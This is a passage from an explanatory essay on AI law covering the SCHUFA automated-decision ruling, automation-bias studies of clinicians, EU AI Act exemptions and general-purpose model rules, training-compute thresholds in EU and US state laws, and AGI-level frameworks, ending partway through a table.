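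In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court considered how easily the word "solely" lets companies avoid the rule. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, referred to as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its methods in broad terms, but it called the weighting of the factors a trade secret and said that the lenders made the decisions.

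If that was right, nobody could be made to explain the score to OQ. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. SCHUFA would not have to give this information because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The court held that calculating the score can itself be the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and the calculation was plainly automated. The effect on the applicant was significant, because the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges also said that treating the score as just a preparatory step would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22. They read the article as a prohibition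 in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that people can demand an intelligible account of how a scorer actually used their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

The ruling makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. SCHUFA might sell the same score to a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off and to a landlord who treats it as one fact among several. Only the bank's use clearly turns the score into an automated decision, and SCHUFA may not know how either customer uses it. The maker of the hospital chatbot was in the same position.

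Whether a lender draws "strongly" on a score is also harder to establish than the judgment suggests. Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a SCHUFA score was a decision, and noted that the court relied on the referring court's description of how lenders behave. Suppose a bank refuses 990 of the 1,000 applicants who score below its cut-off. The bank may not be relying strongly on the score, because a loan officer who never saw it might have refused most of the same people over their unpaid debts. A regulator would learn more from the cases in which the score and the rest of the file disagree. If the bank follows the score in nearly all of those, the officer is contributing very little to the decision.

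EU legislators have not yet amended Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning its right into a list of conditions under which firms may make solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, a firm could use the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed their position on the wider package of data protection changes. Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, White reported the following day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Commission's text keeps the word "solely", so lenders would still have to work out how much human involvement is enough.

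### What happens when people check the machine

The US exemption and Article 22 are both based on the assumption that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong. Several experiments have tested this assumption with doctors and language models.

The most direct test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025). It involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. The doctors with clean advice scored 85 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73 percent, a gap of 14 points after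 statistical adjustment. The loss on the flawed cases was presumably larger, because half the cases in that group came with sound advice. The trial shows that trained doctors missed many of the errors, but not whether bad advice was worse than none, because no group worked without advice.

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

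Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

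Later trials found larger gains. Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 doctors on how to manage a patient's care, where there is often no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it, about as well as GPT-4 alone, and took about two minutes longer per case. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, built a version of the model to work jointly with clinicians and tested it with 70 of them. Accuracy was 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when the clinician gave an opinion before the AI and 85 percent when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 90 percent, but the study was too small to show that it was more accurate than clinicians working with it.

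So doctors usually do better with the model's help, but these trials don't show that the two together do better than the model alone, as Ehrenfeld's claim requires. All of these trials used versions of GPT-4, and newer models are much stronger, so the gap between doctor and model on written cases has probably grown. But in a written case, someone has already taken the history and selected the relevant facts, which a doctor with a real patient has to do first.

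The results fit a broader pattern in earlier experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, the kind that matters legally. The result also depended on whether the people or the AI were better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People who were better at the task also seem to have been better at knowing when to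 trust the AI.

If this pattern holds, human review improves accuracy most where the machine is weak, so the accuracy argument for review weakens as machines improve. But there are other reasons for review. If the debt on OQ's file had belonged to someone else with the same name, a better model would have produced a more confident wrong answer, and she would have needed a person who could listen to her and correct the record. The right to contest a decision covers that case, and none of these experiments tested it.

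Having the software check the clinician, rather than the reverse, may work better. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), by a team that included OpenAI staff, covers nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A language model read the clinician's notes during the visit and raised an alert if something looked wrong, and the clinician decided how to respond. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The study did not find a significant difference in patient outcomes.

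### The reviewer who only signs

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a week and has five employees who each spend 40 hours approving the computer's decisions. If they take no breaks, they have 72 seconds per application. On paper, a person makes every decision, so none is "solely" automated. This is the "token human" that Snyder Caron and Gupta warned about, and the experiments suggest that conscientious employees might not do much better.

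The SCHUFA ruling closes part of the gap, because a credit score can itself count as the decision if an employee draws strongly on it. But in that case, one company calculated the applicant's score and another used it. It is less clear how far the reasoning applies when a bank calculates its own scores and has its own staff approve them. The EU AI Act raises a similar difficulty, because some of its exemptions cover systems that only prepare for or assist a human assessment.

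A nominal reviewer can also end up with the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Medical groups seem aware of the danger. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that they have lobbied the FDA to hold the makers responsible for how well these tools work, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. If that is true, doctors may not be able to do much checking.

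Some regulators have responded by defining what counts as human review. European data protection authorities said in 2018 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". California's privacy regulations are more specific, counting a person as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

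An inspector can check much of this. Computer logs record how long each file stayed open, and the bank's rules show whether a clerk needs a manager's permission to overrule the score. How often reviewers overrule the machine is harder to interpret. A rate of 0.5 percent might mean that the machine is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped reading. To find out which, the inspector could plant errors, as Qazi and colleagues did. Airports already test their screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

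But a person with the authority, time and information to catch a mistake may still miss it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, he thinks, the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems. He would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm.

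The other reply is to test the person and the system together. The best example is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two arrangements. In the usual one, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software marked suspicious areas and scored each scan for risk, and only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists. The trial compared the arrangements as wholes, so it did not have to separate the radiologists' contribution from the software's. Screening with the software found 29 percent more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading by 44 percent. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per thousand women with the software and 1.76 without it, so the new arrangement was at least as safe.

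The FDA is considering something similar for generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that ranks software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that makers would test the finished product as they intend people to use it, rather than the underlying model alone. The tests could include trials with clinicians. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), one of the ten proposed groups of laboratory tests would cover automation bias. The FDA also takes the view that an instruction is still an instruction when it comes with a line such as "talk to your doctor".

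None of this is policy yet. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is for discussion only and isn't meant to settle whether the agency has the legal power to do any of it. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA paper leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, so a maker still has to start with the four criteria.

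A joint test also applies only to the combination of staff and model tested, which changes if a hospital halves its staff or a supplier updates the model. The FDA is asking whether continued monitoring after release could make up for some of this uncertainty.

Joint testing would be harder in lending. The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that screening had missed, because those women eventually became ill. A bank can count the borrowers who default, but it can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway. For someone like OQ, the reviewer's authority, time and information therefore matter more.

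## General-purpose models and computing thresholds in the EU AI Act and US state laws

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also covers credit scoring, which it lists as a "high-risk" use of AI. It comes closer than any other major statute to having all three categories, though not under those names. It exempts some software because the task is narrow and some because a person has already done the work, and it puts separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models. It decides which of those companies have the heaviest duties mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the same measure.

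### Narrow tasks and finished human work

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include hiring, grading students, awarding welfare benefits and policing. A company that sells AI for one of them will have to manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. Article 6(3) lifts most of these duties if the system poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *Article 6*, the official online text, gives four conditions, and a system needs to meet only one:

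1. The provider intends it to perform a "narrow procedural task".
2. The provider intends it to improve the result of work that a person has already finished.
3. The provider intends it to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not mean it to replace or influence the finished human assessment without proper human review.
4. The provider intends it to do preparatory work for an assessment on the high-risk list.

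The provider is the company that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. Recital 53, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives examples. Those for the first condition, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include sorting incoming documents into categories and spotting duplicates among many applications. Software that makes a finished draft sound more professional meets the second condition, software that checks whether a teacher has departed from her usual grading pattern meets the third, and software that translates documents before someone assesses them meets the fourth.

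The first condition is the Act's counterpart of narrow AI, but "narrow" here describes the task rather than the system. A general chatbot can meet the condition when it sorts job applications by department, even though it could also write the job advertisement. A program that only rejects applicants can't meet it. The Act thereby avoids the label "narrow AI", which groups spam filters with missile guidance.

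The second and third conditions cover augmented AI in which the person works before the software does. The order matters because a teacher who has already marked the essays can't have copied her marks from the software, and an inspector can check the order from the files' time stamps. In the SCHUFA case, the score came before the lender's decision. The teacher might still change her marks after seeing the software's comments. The third condition then depends on proper human review, which has the weaknesses found in the experiments on doctors.

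However, a system in one of the high-risk fields is always high-risk if it profiles people, which in EU law means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work, finances, health or reliability. A credit score does this, so SCHUFA could not avoid the rules by calling its score preparatory. Software that translates job applications may be exempt, but software that ranks the applicants by how long they are likely to stay is not, even if a manager reads every application. This rule is also hard to reconcile with the recital's example, because comparing a teacher's marks with her earlier ones looks a lot like evaluating her performance at work.

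Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They have to write down their reasons before selling the system, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept it but shortened the form. Registration gives inspectors a list of the companies claiming the exemption, which they would otherwise lack. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Freshfields explains, a provider can't break a hiring system into small procedural steps and exempt each one. Only components that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose are exempt.

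The exemption does not cover AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, which are listed separately in Annex I. Software that marks suspicious patches on a mammogram can therefore be high-risk even if a radiologist reads every scan. Under US law, too, such software is a device even with that review.

### Models without a purpose

The Commission's first draft of the Act, published in April 2021, sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no category for general-purpose models. The final Act still defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officials have to look for that purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

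Sorting by purpose did not work for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020 for almost any task involving text. If OpenAI had no high-risk use in mind, the draft's high-risk duties would not have applied to it. They would have applied to a company that built a hiring tool on GPT-3. That company was less able than OpenAI to carry them out, because it had not chosen the training data and could not inspect the model.

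EU legislators took more than two years to settle how the AI Act should treat general-purpose AI. In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states, circulated a text that mentioned general-purpose AI mainly to specify that offering it did not by itself bring its makers under the Act. By December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a separate set of duties for "foundation models". In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a promising start-up in the field, Mistral, and Germany had another, Aleph Alpha.

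The compromise of December 2023 gave every maker of a general-purpose model some fairly light duties. Makers have to document the model, give information about it to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Makers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

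Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the legal duties of a provider. A hospital that used a general chatbot in a high-risk way its maker never intended would therefore be responsible for that use, while the maker would keep its duties for the model. To enforce the hospital's duties, the authorities would still have to find out that the use had changed.

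### Why a general-purpose model need not be general AI

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition doesn't refer to human performance, so a model that translates, summarises and writes passable emails can qualify even if it does all three worse than a competent adult. It also doesn't require anyone to test the model's social or emotional behaviour.

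Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the class with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This test doesn't involve a comparison with people either, so officials don't have to decide which people would be representative. But the standard rises whenever a better model appears, so a model could meet it on release and fall well short a year later without becoming any less dangerous.

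A system that met any common definition of general AI would almost certainly also be a general-purpose model. If a company sold one in Europe, the Act would apply without anyone having to decide whether it was general AI. But the Act excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and a recital also excludes purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory could therefore keep its strongest model for its own research and stay largely outside the rules.

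### Estimating training compute

"Significant generality" is too vague for a company to apply, so the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 that include a computing threshold. As a first indication, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. According to Freshfields, the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²², which would have covered more models.

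The 10²³ compute threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose however much compute went into it, and a model below the threshold can still qualify if it is competent at enough different tasks. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold when the guidelines came out, and another 126 that might be.

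The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters based on the correct answer.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of one that Meta released in 2024, the sum is:

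6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 63 times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model but below 10²⁵, the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk. The model would have crossed that threshold if trained on about 24 trillion tokens. The table compares it with three other models and includes the 10²⁶ threshold that California and New York use.

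| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Highest line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small language model | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²² | None |
| The worked example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| A hypothetical larger model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

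Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and put the model in the wrong class.

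An auditor can check the total amount of computation from the hardware used. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second will perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. Invoices and computer logs record the number of chips and the length of the run. The developer has to plan both in advance, so the total can be estimated before the model exists, when its abilities can't yet be tested.

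Under the EU AI Act, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, so crossing the threshold mainly shifts the burden of argument onto the provider. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on evidence such as its test results or its number of users.

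The guidelines also use compute to determine when a company that adapts someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one, with an indicative threshold of a third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose a hospital trains the 70-billion-parameter model further on a billion tokens of its own medical notes. That takes about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations, which is 1/5,000 of the 2.1 × 10²⁴ threshold for that model.

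### When the EU rules take effect

The Act became law in August 2024, with start dates spread over three years. By late 2025, the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were behind schedule, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce them. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed that those rules start once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so that companies could plan. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators separated the AI changes from a wider package and passed them quickly because the high-risk rules were due to start on August 2, 2026. The amendments came into force on July 27.

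| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model makers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

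Makers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The duties on model makers, which were not in the first draft, began more than two years before the duties on high-risk uses, which were the core of that draft. The exemptions for narrow tasks and finished human work have also moved to December 2027, because the high-risk duties do not apply until then.

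The European Parliament and Council also clarified that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin can generally stay there, and its maker can keep selling identical copies, until the design changes significantly. This gives a company that expects to struggle with the rules a reason to release its product before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes, which may not be good for safety.

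In the commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, complains that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU only gained time. That seems right about the high-risk rules, since most of the obligations remain and only the dates have changed much. White & Case similarly tells its clients that the delay does not materially reduce the work of complying.

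Enforcement against model makers has begun on schedule. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a company's estimate of its training compute now has financial consequences.

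### California, New York and Illinois

The US laws cover fewer companies. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since January 1, 2026. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks, which is close to the EU's general-purpose model. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. That threshold is ten times the EU's line for systemic risk. A company that trains a frontier model is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

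Every frontier developer in California must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The duty to send summaries covers some unreleased models that the EU Act leaves out. Large developers that break the rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

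The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to look more like California's. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million.

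Illinois's SB 315 also combines compute with revenue and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028. The law is mainly meant to have auditors check developers' safety claims, but they could also check the compute estimate.

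None of the three laws requires a regulator to decide whether a model is generally intelligent. A regulator can usually tell from the training records and the company's accounts whether the law applies. SB 53's "generality of output" requirement could be disputed for a very large model built for one scientific purpose, but hardly for the chatbots that legislators had in mind.

Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion from investors and trains a model with 10²⁷ operations, but hasn't sold anything yet. Under California's law, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it does not have to publish a framework. A supermarket chain that trained the same model would have to, because its grocery sales count towards the law's revenue threshold. The start-up is arguably riskier, because it has less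 experience and is under more pressure to release something.

The argument for a revenue test is that safety paperwork costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made a version of this argument in November 2026, out of concern for smaller firms and independent developers. He was opposing a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which, as reported, had no revenue test. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ operations, so the proposal would cover models with a hundredth of their compute. At the chip speed used above, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A funded start-up could easily afford that but a hobbyist could not, so Sacks is right about some of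 the smaller firms. A revenue test like California's would address much of his objection.

### How well compute tracks ability

Legislators adopted compute thresholds because, for most of the past decade, models trained with more compute were better at nearly everything. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations first appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ dates from the same autumn. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model at the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about twice the EU's threshold.

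The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a much less natural place for a line now. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, because developers kept finding better methods. If that pace had continued from December 2023 to December 2026, the compute needed would have halved four and a half times, and a developer could match a 10²⁵ model of 2023 with about 4.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a twentieth of the original. The estimate has a wide margin of error and is based on how well models predict text, so it is weak evidence about any particular dangerous ability. But individual models also show that less compute can be enough. DeepSeek-V3, which is below the EU's line, beat the original GPT-4 on many standard tests with about a sixth of the estimated compute.

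Developers can also improve a model's results after training by using more compute on each answer. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning, or tries a problem a hundred times and picks the best attempt, can often solve problems that it fails on a single quick try. Villalobos and Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023) that for some tasks a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using ten to a hundred times more compute on each answer. The legal thresholds don't count the compute used to produce answers, but they do count further training before release, including the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, so they leave out less than critics sometimes suggest.

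Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Training compute also doesn't measure what a model has learned. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute that analyzes and generates DNA sequences, was trained in 2025 with about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. It is a narrow system that doesn't generate human language, so it doesn't meet the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model, and its compute is far below the state laws' threshold. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data because they were worried about misuse. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained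 mainly on biological sequences, but the current laws have no equivalent.

Newsom used a similar argument in September 2024 to veto SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill with a threshold of 10²⁶. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. SB 1047 would have made developers build in a way to shut a model down and exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report information. This difference helps reconcile the two decisions, because a rough threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light.

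### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute on roughly those grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that it is a crude proxy for risk, but argue that regulators should use it as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use tests of what a model can do to decide which precautions it needs. Compute suits the initial filtering because a developer knows it before training starts, an outsider can check it, and measuring it costs very little compared with training. A compute threshold also leaves most developers unaffected.

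Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, and that governments chose their thresholds without good evidence that danger begins at those levels. A threshold that misses dangerous models is a bad filter, even if regulators carefully examine the models it catches.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that better methods let more people reach a given ability, but that the best-funded developers usually reach new abilities first because they can use the same methods with more compute. If so, a high threshold will still tend to cover the first model that can do something dangerous, though it will not cover the cheaper models that later match it. This gives governments some warning before the cheaper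 models arrive.

Compute thresholds meet Schuett's requirements of precision and practicability, but they do badly on flexibility unless someone keeps updating them. Both the EU and California planned for updates. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether the legislature should update SB 53's definitions.

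The Commission has been slow to use its power. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported in February that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold that year but had given lower priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. That order is odd, because the Commission would need the other criteria to identify a dangerous model below the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said that tens of models would probably cross the 10²⁵ threshold in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it although experts and national governments had urged it to. The July amendments did not change the threshold.

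It is unclear whether the threshold should rise or fall. As training runs get bigger, more models cross 10²⁵ and the class stops being a short list of the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise the threshold. As methods improve, models below 10²⁵ can do what only models above it could do in 2023, which is a reason to lower it. The choice depends on what the class is for. The threshold should rise if the class is meant to contain the most advanced models at any given time, as the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities suggests. If the class is meant to contain every model that could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, and the Commission would have to test many more models to find the few that could.

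## Tests that try to measure how general an AI system is

A law that applied to general AI would need a test of ability, because training compute is easy to count but doesn't show what a finished model can do. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have tried to design such a test.

### Levels of AGI

Many later attempts build on a Google DeepMind paper usually known as "Levels of AGI". Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine definitions of general AI and argued that many leave it unclear which tasks and which people they mean. They replaced the single threshold with a grid that rates narrow and general systems separately at each level of performance.

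| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
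| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The grid specifies which people an AI system is compared with more clearly than either of the US bills that defined general AI. From level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. A system reaches a level if it performs at least that well on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT could write short essays at the "competent" level, but it was only an "emerging" general AI because it did not reach "competent" on most tasks.

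The tasks are still undecided. Morris and colleagues thought a proper test should include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but they did not write one. They also declined to set a pass mark, though they expected it to be a very high percentage, probably not 100. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. This suits researchers because any fixed list becomes outdated, but it suits regulators less well because a model's legal category could change even if the company had not changed the model. A legislature could avoid this by fixing one version of the test for each year.

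One of the paper's principles would have helped the drafters of S. 2604, whose definition depended on a system's "potential". Morris and colleagues use the word to mean an ability that a system has shown in a test, whether or not anyone has put it to use, so a model that might acquire the ability after more training would not count.

The paper also places augmented AI on a separate scale of autonomy. At the bottom, a person does everything without AI. Above that, the AI can be a tool for routine sub-tasks, a consultant that does substantial work when a person asks, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads while a person guides it, or an agent that works alone. The radiologist who shows a scan to a chatbot is using it as a consultant. If the hospital starts sending the chatbot's findings straight to patients, the same model becomes an agent. Morris and colleagues argue that greater ability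 allows more autonomy but doesn't require it, so a hospital could keep even a very capable system as a consultant.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also treats autonomy as a design decision separate from ability. Its scale describes the role of the person instead of the AI. The person can be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The loan officer with 72 seconds for each file is an approver. A drafter who borrowed from both papers would need to be careful with the word "consultant", which refers to the human in this paper and the machine in the other.

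Google DeepMind published a successor, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which says that a lack of empirical grounding makes it hard for policymakers to write effective rules. It proposes a list of the human mental abilities that a general AI should match. Another group had already published such a list, with scores.

### Ten abilities borrowed from human testing

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define general AI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this testable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human ability behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it over decades by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the theory, weighted each at 10 percent and scored two OpenAI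 models on them.

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
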